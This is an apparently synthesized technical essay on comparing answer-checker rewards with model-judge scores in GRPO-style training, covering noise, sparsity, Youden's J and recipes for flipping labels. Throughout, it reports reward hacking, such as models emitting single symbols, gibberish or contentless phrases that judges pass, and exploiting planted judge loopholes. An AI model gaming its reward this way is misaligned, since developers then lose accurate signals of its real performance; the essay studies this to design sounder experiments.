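# Equalizing noise, sparsity and density of reward signals when comparing outcome rewards with judge scores

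## How an outcome reward and a judge's score differ as training signals

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or a second model gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method after a model has learned from large amounts of text, mostly to improve its mathematics and programming, but also to shape its answers to open-ended questions.

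An outcome reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns a number, usually 1 or 0. A judge score comes from a learned model, such as a reward model trained on human preferences or a language model prompted to grade, and it often lies on a scale with many steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this stage of training, advises using a program to check results wherever the task allows it, because a program takes very little compute and returns the same score every time. That leaves judges for qualities no program can check, such as helpfulness.

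An outcome reward or a judge's score can rise while the model gets no better, or even gets worse, at what its developers wanted. This is called gaming, or reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives examples of both. Some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a standard programming benchmark, an automated attacker could pass the tests with a patch known to be wrong.

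### The two-arm experiment

Judges are generally trusted less than outcome rewards. The usual reason, given in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), is that a judge is only a model of correctness, and a strong enough optimizer eventually finds where that model is wrong. The paper demonstrates this by selection, drawing N candidate answers, keeping the one the scorer ranks highest, and then raising N. With a check that executed the answers, true quality kept rising, to 0.83, but with a learned verifier it peaked near N = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by N = 2,048.

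To test whether the same holds in training, an experimenter can train one model twice, on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. One arm (a set of runs that share a reward) gets the outcome reward, and the other gets the judge score. The experimenter uses an oracle reward, the best available measure of intended performance, only for evaluation. If the training reward exceeds the oracle reward by more in the judge arm, that arm has gamed its reward more. The difference may be due to grounding, meaning that the outcome reward depends on what happened, while the judge score depends on an opinion of it.

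Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this one in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In one arm the reward came from a rule-based answer checker, and in the others a language model also rechecked the answers the checker had rejected. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference for correctness. Average benchmark accuracy peaked at 57.3% when an off-the-shelf model did the rechecking, against 55.0% for the checker alone. They then fine-tuned that model for verification, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. When they used the fine-tuned model in training, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 iterations.

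This result can't be attributed to the use of a judge alone, because the arms also differed in how often their verifiers erred and in which direction. The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected about 14% of correct ones. All of these verifiers gave a plain verdict of correct or incorrect. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 would have differed from the checker in several more ways, and why those differences matter depends on how a reward changes the model.

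### From rewards to updates

Huang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe as the workhorse of this kind of training. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

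Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds once, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the standard deviation is zero and the formula breaks down, so standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The model then learns nothing from the reward on that problem. With any numerical reward, including a judge's score, a group of responses is informative when its rewards are not all equal.

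### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term depends on the response and covers features other than quality that raise or lower the judge's score, such as length, flattery or a particular layout. The noise term is what changes when the judge scores the same response again. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while average true quality stalls or falls. Training cannot raise the average noise term in this way, because the average of pure noise does not depend on what the model writes.

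The equation also fits outcome rewards. A deterministic checker always returns the same verdict for the same answer, so the noise term is zero and all the checker's errors belong to the bias term. For example, a checker that compares strings may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5", and a model can learn to write "1/2".

Judges' scores are both noisy and sensitive to wording and order. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two faults by scoring the same response repeatedly to detect noise, then scoring rewritten versions with the same meaning to detect sensitivity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in two judges' scores came from scoring the same responses again. This noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points. If the noise is normal and independent, scoring each response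 once would put the better one first only about 59% to 66% of the time (calculated from the published figures, not a result in the paper).

Averaging many scores removes noise but not bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks came from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature hardly changed how harsh or lenient each judge was.

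A pass/fail reward has two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that fail. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi's survey lists an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 10.4% for a rule-based checker, and an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% for a language-model verifier. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct responses, but this isn't true of every outcome reward, since incomplete test suites mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

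The error rates do not show whether the errors are random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or response. Flipping one in ten verdicts at random produces such errors. Their rate stays constant through training, and they shrink the average learning signal by a factor called Youden's J. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword, so its rate can shift as the model learns to trigger or avoid the error.

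A lower error rate can accompany less gaming even when both arms use judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two judges as training rewards, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts and one that agreed on 92%. Under the stronger judge, training reward and the panel's reward stayed close throughout. Gupta and Joshi report that under a weak judge on medical prompts, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. Two judges differ in more than accuracy, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the error rate, but it shows how much a two-arm result could depend on the choice of judge.

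Rewards without errors can still differ in how much information they give. Sparsity is how rarely a reward gives different scores to the responses the model samples for the same prompt. Density is how many grades a reward has and how many places in a response it scores. Scale is the range of the scores, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 10. Density and scale depend only on the reward, but sparsity also depends on the model. For example, a pass-or-fail check that separates responses well on problems that are moderately hard for the model may separate almost none on very hard ones.

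### How many groups carry a signal

If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time and the trainer samples eight responses, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. Under a binary outcome reward, then, only about 34% of groups contain both successes and failures, which makes them informative. A judge with a continuous scale almost never gives eight different responses the same score, so nearly all of its groups are informative. After the same number of training steps, the judge arm has had about three times as many informative groups as the outcome arm. It may game its reward more just because it has undergone more optimization.

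The size of the imbalance depends heavily on difficulty. Bay and Yearick give the chance that a group of G responses is uninformative as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate. With eight responses and a 50% success rate, this chance is under 1%, so the two arms get nearly the same number of informative groups. With a 1% success rate, the chance is 92%, and the judge arm gets about thirteen times as many informative groups as the outcome arm.

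Estimates based on an average success rate usually understate the share of uninformative groups. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics in groups of four. Its starting accuracy of roughly 25% implied that 32% of groups would be uninformative, but the training log of one run showed 69%, because the model solved some problems nearly always and others never, and both kinds produce unanimous groups. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, Bay and Yearick put the uninformative share at 44% for groups of eight. A continuous judge would produce about 1.8 times as many informative groups there.

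Having three times as many informative groups does not necessarily produce three times as much learning. Bay and Yearick show that, for binary rewards, the size of a group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so a group with one success in eight produces a smaller update than an evenly split one. They give no corresponding figure for a judge's scores.

The extra groups also provide a different kind of signal. If intended performance means a correct final answer, eight wrong responses all have the same true quality, and any difference in the judge's scores is bias or noise. Some of that bias may be useful, such as giving more credit to working that is nearly right. The rest rewards habits unrelated to solving the problem, and these groups contain no correct answer to outweigh them.

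The rest of the experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how much the supply of signal alone can change a result. After 200 steps with groups of four, a version of GRPO had raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. The researchers then compared each reward with a fixed reference instead of the group mean, so that groups whose responses all received the same reward also contributed signal. Accuracy reached 73.8% with the same answer check and group size. Larger groups also helped, and the original method reached 81.7% with eight responses per prompt. An outcome arm stuck at 28.4% might well have looked free of gaming only because it had learned so little.

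Models also take time to start gaming a judge. Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge in eight settings. The model began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of them, and never did in the other two. A comparison at a fixed step can therefore measure a fast-learning arm after exploitation has begun and a slow-learning arm before it has.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

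Differences of scale matter less under GRPO. If a judge marks out of 100 instead of 10, each score's distance from the group mean and the group's standard deviation both grow tenfold, so their ratio, the advantage, does not change.

The same division can make a trivial spread count as much as a large one. If a judge gives seven equally good responses 7.00 and an eighth, no better, 7.01, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight in the earlier example. Binary rewards cannot produce this effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that, in groups of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the divisor stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. The paper also presents a worst case for a reward averaged over 40 people's choices, in which a single person's vote can count as much as a unanimous one. One model's training diverged under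 such a reward, while a different model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of the division by removing it. With scores from a reward model, the win rate on creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. With binary rewards on mathematics, the change made little difference. A different judge, GPT-4o, decided the wins, so the creative-writing gain depends on its judgment, but the contrast between the two rewards is consistent with the arithmetic.

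Leaving out the division by the standard deviation in both arms brings the scale problem back. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward cannot exceed 0.5, while that of scores from 1 to 10 can easily reach 2, so the judge arm takes larger steps. Both keeping and omitting the division therefore affect the two arms unequally. The table lists the usual differences between the rewards and the gap in gaming that each difference could produce on its own.

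| Difference | Outcome reward, usually | Judge score, usually | Gaming gap it could produce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Depends on the result | Depends on a model's opinion of the response | More in the judge arm: a response can improve the opinion without improving the result |
| False positives | Rare for answer checkers, commoner for weak tests | Often frequent | More in the arm with more of them, if the model can learn to cause them |
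| False negatives | Common for correct answers in unusual forms | Vary by judge | Less in the arm with more of them, because it learns more slowly |
| Random noise | Little or none | Often large | Less in the judge arm at a given step, because noise slows learning |
| Sparsity | High on very hard or very easy prompts | Low | More in the judge arm at equal steps, because more groups are informative |
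| Density | Two grades | Many grades | More in the judge arm: small preferences separate equally correct responses |
| Scale | 0 to 1 | Often wider | None with division by the standard deviation; without it, more in the judge arm |

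## The case for comparing the two rewards as they come

A developer training a mathematics model must choose between an answer checker and a judge. Each has its own error rates, scale and share of informative groups, and all of these affect training together. If a model trained with the judge games its reward more, for whatever reason, the developer has a reason to prefer the checker. An experimenter who first makes the checker err as often as the judge is no longer testing a reward that a developer would use.

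The case is stronger if the low error rate comes from grounding. An answer checker rarely accepts a wrong answer because it compares the answer with a key. Adding false positives removes part of the key's benefit, so a comparison made afterwards understates it. Sparsity also comes from grounding. A check on results gives eight wrong answers the same reward because none of them achieved the result.

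Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that it is sound to choose rule-based rewards because they resist gaming. They reason that false positives do more harm than false negatives when Youden's J is equal. They add that switching from rules to a judge is dangerous only if the model can learn to trigger the judge's false positives.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of switching rewards is the change in gaming when an experimenter replaces the outcome reward with a judge and lets the signal statistics change too. The direct effect of grounding is the change when the experimenter makes the same switch but holds error rates, sparsity, density and scale fixed. The table gives invented figures for gaming, measured as the number of points by which the training reward exceeds the oracle reward.

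| | With the outcome reward's statistics | With the judge's statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 2 | 6 |
| Judge score | 5 | 12 |

A two-arm experiment yields only the 2 and the 12, a total effect of 10 points. The direct effect is 3 points if both arms have the outcome reward's statistics, and 6 points if both have the judge's. The two values differ because, in this example, the judge's statistics add more gaming to a judge than to an outcome reward. Anyone reporting a direct effect has to state which statistics both arms shared.

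The developer needs the figure of 10. A researcher who wants to know whether checking results prevents gaming needs the 3 or the 6, unless the statistics are a consequence of checking results. Some aren't, such as the number of grades in a judge's score, which depends on the judge's prompt because the same model can answer yes or no or give a mark out of ten.

Checking results does not guarantee few false positives either. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in one programming benchmark lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. In a logic benchmark whose checker looked only at the predicted labels, up to 74% of one trained model's answers on hard tasks listed labels instead of finding the rule. A total effect is therefore specific to the outcome reward and judge being compared, and part of it may come from choices that have little to do with grounding.

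### Comparisons with pass-or-fail judges

Huang and colleagues compared whole rewards in this way. They tried four models for rechecking the rules' rejections, including the off-the-shelf model and its fine-tuned version. Three of the four were generative, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The fourth was discriminative and gave only the verdict. They also tested each model separately with 13 kinds of planted attack, such as empty symbols or a claim that the answer was correct.

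| Reward | Attacks that fooled the model, average | Best benchmark average | Gaming during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Not applicable | 55.0% | None detected |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf generative model | 12.3% | 57.3% | None detected |
| Rules and the same model after fine-tuning | 18.8% | 55.6% | From about step 450 |
| Rules and another fine-tuned generative model | 7.7% | 57.0% | None detected |
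| Rules and a discriminative model | 0.4% | Not reported | None detected; reward gap below 0.004 |

In the run with gaming, the model learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Its training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward, based on GPT-4o's verdicts, fell steeply. The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On a second mathematics set, gaming began at about step 400, and the best benchmark average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. On general science questions, gaming began at about step 200, and accuracy on a graduate-level test was 35.9%, compared with 41.4% for rules alone and 36.4% before training.

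These results give a developer reason to prefer the discriminative model or the better generative ones to rules alone, and reason not to use one fine-tuned verifier. The size of the effect also depends on when training stops. On the first dataset, the best checkpoint from the run with gaming scored slightly above the best one from rules alone, so a developer who tracked accuracy and stopped in time would have done at least as well as with rules.

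The results are weaker evidence about grounding, because the arms also differed in their errors. On the first dataset the rules recognized 93.5% of correct answers, and the combinations recognized 97% or more. The number of informative groups probably differed too, since accepting a correct answer that the rules had rejected can turn a group of eight failures into a mixed one. Scale and group size were the same. Every arm used the answer key, including the models, so the experiment compared a program and a model at checking answers against the same key. It can't show what happens when a judge has no result to check against.

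The absence of gaming in three of the model arms also does not show that their verifiers were safe. Planted attacks often fooled the off-the-shelf model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. A stronger model might have found it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more complete failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, using a 72-billion-parameter judge that saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and replied yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and almost all of them became generic opening phrases with no answer. On 5,000 other questions, the judge passed about 90% of these outputs. The same judge had agreed closely with human markers on ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement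 and 0 is the level expected by chance).

This judge gave only two grades, as an outcome reward does, so severe gaming does not require a fine scale. But Zhao and colleagues describe no matched run with an outcome reward, so the total effect cannot be calculated. A program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the key should reject a response that contains no answer, so this form of gaming would probably have earned no reward in an outcome arm. That supports the case for comparing whole rewards, but it is an inference from how checkers work, not a measurement. A model trained in an outcome arm could still have gamed its reward in some other way.

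The collapse is also a reason to doubt GPT-4o as an oracle. Huang and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with human ones, with a kappa of 0.93. But Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted one opening phrase with no content as a correct answer to 53.6% of grade-school mathematics questions. The two teams used different prompts, so the 53.6% figure does not apply directly to Huang and colleagues' oracle, but an oracle with this weakness would understate gaming of the same kind.

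### A comparison with graded scores

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers open-ended medical and science questions, where no program can check the answer. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of criteria, and a judge decided which ones the response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, a graded score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times with identical training settings, using a weak judge once and a strong judge once in each field.

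The researchers measured gaming every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three members of a reference panel rejected. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because rejection had to be unanimous.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
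| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Scores on an outside medical benchmark fit this pattern. Training with the weak judge produced a score that peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while training with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on medical questions, showed about the same 25-point rise in wrongly credited criteria, so the weak judge's failures were not limited to a small model.

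A developer deciding whether to pay for the stronger judge could act on this, with some caution because each configuration had only one run. But the comparison has no outcome arm, so it cannot measure the total or direct effect of grounding. The two judges used the same rubrics and scale but differed in both kinds of error. On medical criteria, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its decisions and wrongly refused it in 6.8%, compared with 4.8% and 3.2% for the strong judge. These are shares of all decisions, not the FPR and FNR defined earlier. The judges may also have spread their scores differently within a group.

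A more accurate judge did not remove every kind of gaming. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong medical judge on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but longer and less accurate, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something. Equalizing the judges' error rates would not fix this weakness, because it was in the rubric.

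### Whether the result carries over to another judge

The main objection to comparing whole rewards is that the total effect is specific to the pair compared and may not hold for other pairs. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, replacing rules alone with a combined verifier led to gaming with the fine-tuned model but not with the other three models. A researcher who had tried only the fine-tuned model would have concluded that model-based verifiers invite gaming, but would have concluded the opposite after trying only the discriminative model.

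The effect on performance can also change direction. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model fell below its starting performance when trained with judges that were at most 81% accurate, but improved with judges that were at least 92% accurate. In another study, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests every combination of four judges, two sets of problems and three random seeds. It counts a form of response as exploited when the share of outputs that take this form and pass despite being wrong has risen by at least five percentage points since the start of training. Measuring the rise keeps a judge's initial errors from counting as gaming. The most vulnerable judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, which also had the highest average attack rate, 23.7%, in the tests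 by Huang and colleagues. The starting behavior of the model being trained also mattered. When the researchers built a judge with a deliberate loophole, one model began exploiting it at step 150. Another, which they had not seeded with the relevant behavior, produced that behavior only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never exploited the loophole.

The same judge can have different error rates on different data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge prompt agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. Small changes to the prompt can shift error rates as much. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their 72-billion-parameter judge's prompt, its average false-positive rate on contentless responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% for competition mathematics, but only from 62.3%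 to 50.1% for broader reasoning questions. A total effect measured with the original prompt might therefore differ greatly from the effect with the revised prompt, at least in mathematics.

Estimating the effect for a new judge by interpolating between two known ones would also be risky. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares what a model learns from a judge with what it learns from an answer key. The judge errors that generalized were structured false negatives, where the judge tends to reject correct answers of a recognizable kind. A mild tendency in the judge became a fixed rule in the trained model, and using several judges did not remove it. The usual measure of gaming would miss this damage because a false negative lowers the training reward instead of inflating it.

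None of this matters much to a developer who has settled on one judge, one prompt and one set of questions, and tests exactly those. But developers replace judges and revise prompts, and with only two arms they would have to repeat the experiment each time. The old result is hard to reuse because, as Wang and colleagues' equation shows, switching from a checker to a judge changes both the bias and the noise in the score. Measuring how much each contributed to the total effect requires at least one more arm, such as an outcome reward with added label noise.

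## Adding label noise until the error rates match

An experimenter can add this third arm by keeping the answer checker and flipping some of its verdicts at random until it accepts the same share of wrong answers, and rejects the same share of correct ones, as the judge. If the model trained on the judge's scores still games its reward more than the model trained on the noisy checker, the difference in error rates can't be the reason. If the gap disappears, error rates alone could explain it.

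A researcher who wants to measure the direct effect of grounding can flip labels. In the hypothetical table above, the flipped labels stand in for the cell with 6 points of gaming, although they reproduce only the judge's error rates, not its scale or density.

### Why random errors shrink the signal by J

Take a judge that gives a plain pass or fail, with an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.15. A correct response passes 85% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.85 and 0.20. Without errors the averages would be 1 and 0. The errors have shrunk the difference from 1 to 0.65, which is Youden's J:

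J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

The average reward of a response is FPR + J × c, where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Every response gets the FPR term, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the error-free signal multiplied by J. This holds only if the errors are random. A judge that favors a certain phrase breaks this condition because it gives some wrong responses a higher chance of passing than others.

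Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to predict the course of GRPO training. They follow p, the probability that the model gives a wrong response to a prompt. Once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In its simplest form, their equation for the change in p is:

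dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor other than J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of training. When J is above 0, wrong responses die out. At 0 there is no systematic learning, and below 0, where the verifier is worse than chance, wrong responses take over. Noise that leaves J above 0 slows training without changing where it ends, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With a penalty on KL distance, which holds the model near its starting point, training instead settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J means lower final accuracy.

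They tested the prediction on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Whether a response's verdict was flipped did not depend on the other responses. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

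| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at the point given by the equation. Responses that ran past the length limit got a reward of 0, which added false negatives as the model got worse and may have contributed to the collapse in the last row. The noisy runs with J above 0 were still behind the clean run when training stopped, so it is unclear whether more training would have closed the gap.

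### A recipe for the flips

The following recipe applies these noise models to a two-arm experiment. It is a proposal, not a published method. The judge has the rates given above, 0.20 and 0.15. The outcome checker has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.10. Let a be the probability of turning a 0 into a 1, and b the probability of turning a 1 into a 0.

The checker gives every wrong response a 0, so an FPR of 0.20 requires a = 0.20. Correct responses can now pass in two ways. The checker may accept one and leave the verdict alone, or reject one and have the flip rescue it. Together these must happen 85% of the time:

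0.90 × (1 − b) + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.85

This gives b ≈ 0.078. The flips multiply the checker's J by 1 − a − b ≈ 0.722, which lowers it from 0.90 to the judge's 0.65.

Matching a real judge can require much more noise. For the rule-based checker and language-model verifier that Gupta and Joshi list for MATH-500, the same calculation gives a = 0.336 and b ≈ 0.104. The experimenter would have to reward about a third of all wrong answers, and the checker's J would fall from about 0.90 to 0.50.

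Flips can't make a checker more accurate, so they can't match it to every judge. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, matching is possible only when the judge's FNR is at least the checker's FNR times (1 − the judge's FPR), which is 0.08 in the example. Huang and colleagues' combined verifiers would probably fail this condition. They rejected less than half as many correct answers as the rules alone, so flips could match the rules to a combined verifier only if that verifier accepted more than half of all wrong answers. When flips can't match the judge, the experimenter would have to improve the checker first or add errors to the judge arm as well.

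The recipe also requires the judge's FPR and FNR, but published evaluations often give precision instead, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Precision depends on how often the model is right. A judge with an FPR of 0.20 and an FNR of 0.15 has a precision of 81% when half the responses are correct, but 18% when only 5% are correct. The experimenter therefore has to estimate both rates against the oracle, using responses from the model in training, and may have to repeat this as the model changes.

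### What the flips do to sparsity

For the earlier prompt, which the model solves 5% of the time, an error-free checker makes about 34% of groups of eight responses informative. The checker in the example, which misses one correct answer in ten, makes about 31% informative. After the flips, a response passes with probability 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 0.23, and the informative share rises to about 88%. But only about 18% of the rewarded responses are then correct, whereas all of them were before the flips.

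Adding label noise has also changed the sparsity. About 63% of the informative groups now contain no correct response. The updates from those groups cancel out on average, but each one moves the model in an arbitrary direction. On a prompt the model never solves, the original checker produces no updates, while the checker with flipped labels produces an update from 83% of groups.

The flips also slow learning by more than the 28% drop in J, because they make passing more common and so raise the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. For groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one falls from 2.24 to 1.33, about 40%. Rad and colleagues' formula, which assumes very large groups, gives a fall of about 65%.

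The two arms may still be well matched. If the judge's errors are random and independent, 88% of its groups are also informative. But an experimenter who compares the flipped outcome arm with the original one would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to noise, because the flipped arm also has nearly three times as many informative groups.

Flips also affect the measurement of gaming. With the rates in the example, the average training reward is 0.20 + 0.65s, where s is the true success rate. Without any gaming, the training reward exceeds the oracle reward by 18 percentage points at a success rate of 5% and falls short of it by 11.5 points at 90%. Two arms with the same error rates would therefore show different gaps if their accuracy differed. The share of wrong responses that pass is a safer measure. It should stay at 0.20 in the flipped arm, and a rise in either arm would mean that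 the model had found wrong answers that its verifier tends to accept.

### Why matching J is not enough

Matching J alone, for instance by adding only false negatives, might save effort but is risky, because rewards with the same J can produce different gains. In Rad and colleagues' two runs at J = 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points over its starting accuracy when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 points when all were false positives.

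The difference comes from the standard deviation, σ. When the model is mostly wrong, a reward with many false negatives is nearly always 0, so σ is small and the rare successes get large advantages. A reward with many false positives is a mixture of 0s and 1s, so σ is larger and the advantages are smaller. At the untrained model's success rate, the average advantage of a correct response over a wrong one is about 0.75 with many false negatives and 0.60 with many false positives (calculated for groups of eight, not a result in the paper).

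By the same calculation, the order reverses once the success rate passes 50%, because the reward with false positives is then nearly always 1 and has the smaller standard deviation. Rad and colleagues' theory of late training is consistent with this, since it predicts that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. They cite their result at J = 0.3 as support for that prediction, but the result is the opposite, as the formula implies for a model that solves fewer than one problem in five. The order of two arms with equal J and different error rates could thus reverse during training, and a comparison of gaming would depend on when the experimenter stopped.

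### Flipping responses, groups or questions

The same two error rates can produce very different training signals, depending on whether the experimenter flips rewards separately for each response or for a whole group at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) works out the algebra for groups. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If each group is reversed with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean advantage. This factor equals J, since FPR and FNR both equal p. Reversing the rewards of single responses has the same effect on the average reward, but it scrambles the ranking within the group.

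When the rates are unequal, Plesner and colleagues decide at random, for each group, whether to turn all its 1s into 0s and, separately, whether to turn all its 0s into 1s. If neither happens, the group keeps its advantages, and if both happen, the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all the rewards become equal and the group provides no training signal. The table uses calculations, not experimental results, to compare this method, applied to the recipe's flips, with deciding separately for each response whether to flip its reward, again at a 5% success rate in groups of eight.

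| | No flips | Flips for each response | Flips for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Informative groups | 31% | 88% | 23% |
| Informative groups with no correct response | 0% | 63% | 0% |

Flipping by group avoids the large increase in informative groups, and about 98% of the groups that remain informative still favor the correct response. But it can't reproduce the difference between false positives and false negatives, because swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances of keeping, reversing or erasing the advantages.

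Plesner and colleagues also tested how the choice of unit affects training. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarded each response with the share of tests it passed, and reversed 10% of outcomes in four ways. The table shows the models' average reward on 90 other problems at the last checkpoint, scored with the true tests.

| What each flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
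|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flips of single responses or outcomes lowered performance by 2 to 5 points, while flips across a whole group lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The difference appeared in both models, but its size is uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. With whole-group flips at noise rates up to 30%, Qwen3 8B's average over two late checkpoints stayed within about 2 points of the clean runs.

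At 50% noise, the test results carried no information, but the model's best score still averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The likely reason is that the researchers didn't flip the penalty for responses with no code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. Experimenters who add noise to an outcome reward should check whether the noise misses any part of it.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) added noise by question, reversing the rewards of all four responses together. With 40% of questions reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise and about 5% before training. At 50%, training collapsed. They argue that flipping single responses would hardly count as noise, because it would only make rewards sparser and slow learning. They report no run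 with such flips, and the results from Plesner and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for GRPO.

The difference in algorithms may explain part of the disagreement. Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, rather than with a group mean as GRPO does. If all four answers to a question are wrong and the experimenter reverses the rewards, PPO can reinforce all four. GRPO gets no learning signal from that question because the four rewards are still equal.

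The two experiments also differ in how often the models saw each question. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, which was about 33 times per problem, so a model that got a wrong reward on a problem usually got correct ones on it later. Lv and colleagues plot 150 steps of 128 items from a pool of 57,000 problems, so a model may never have seen a question twice. A judge that misreads a question may misread it every time. To imitate that, the experimenter would have to draw the flips once for each question and reuse them.

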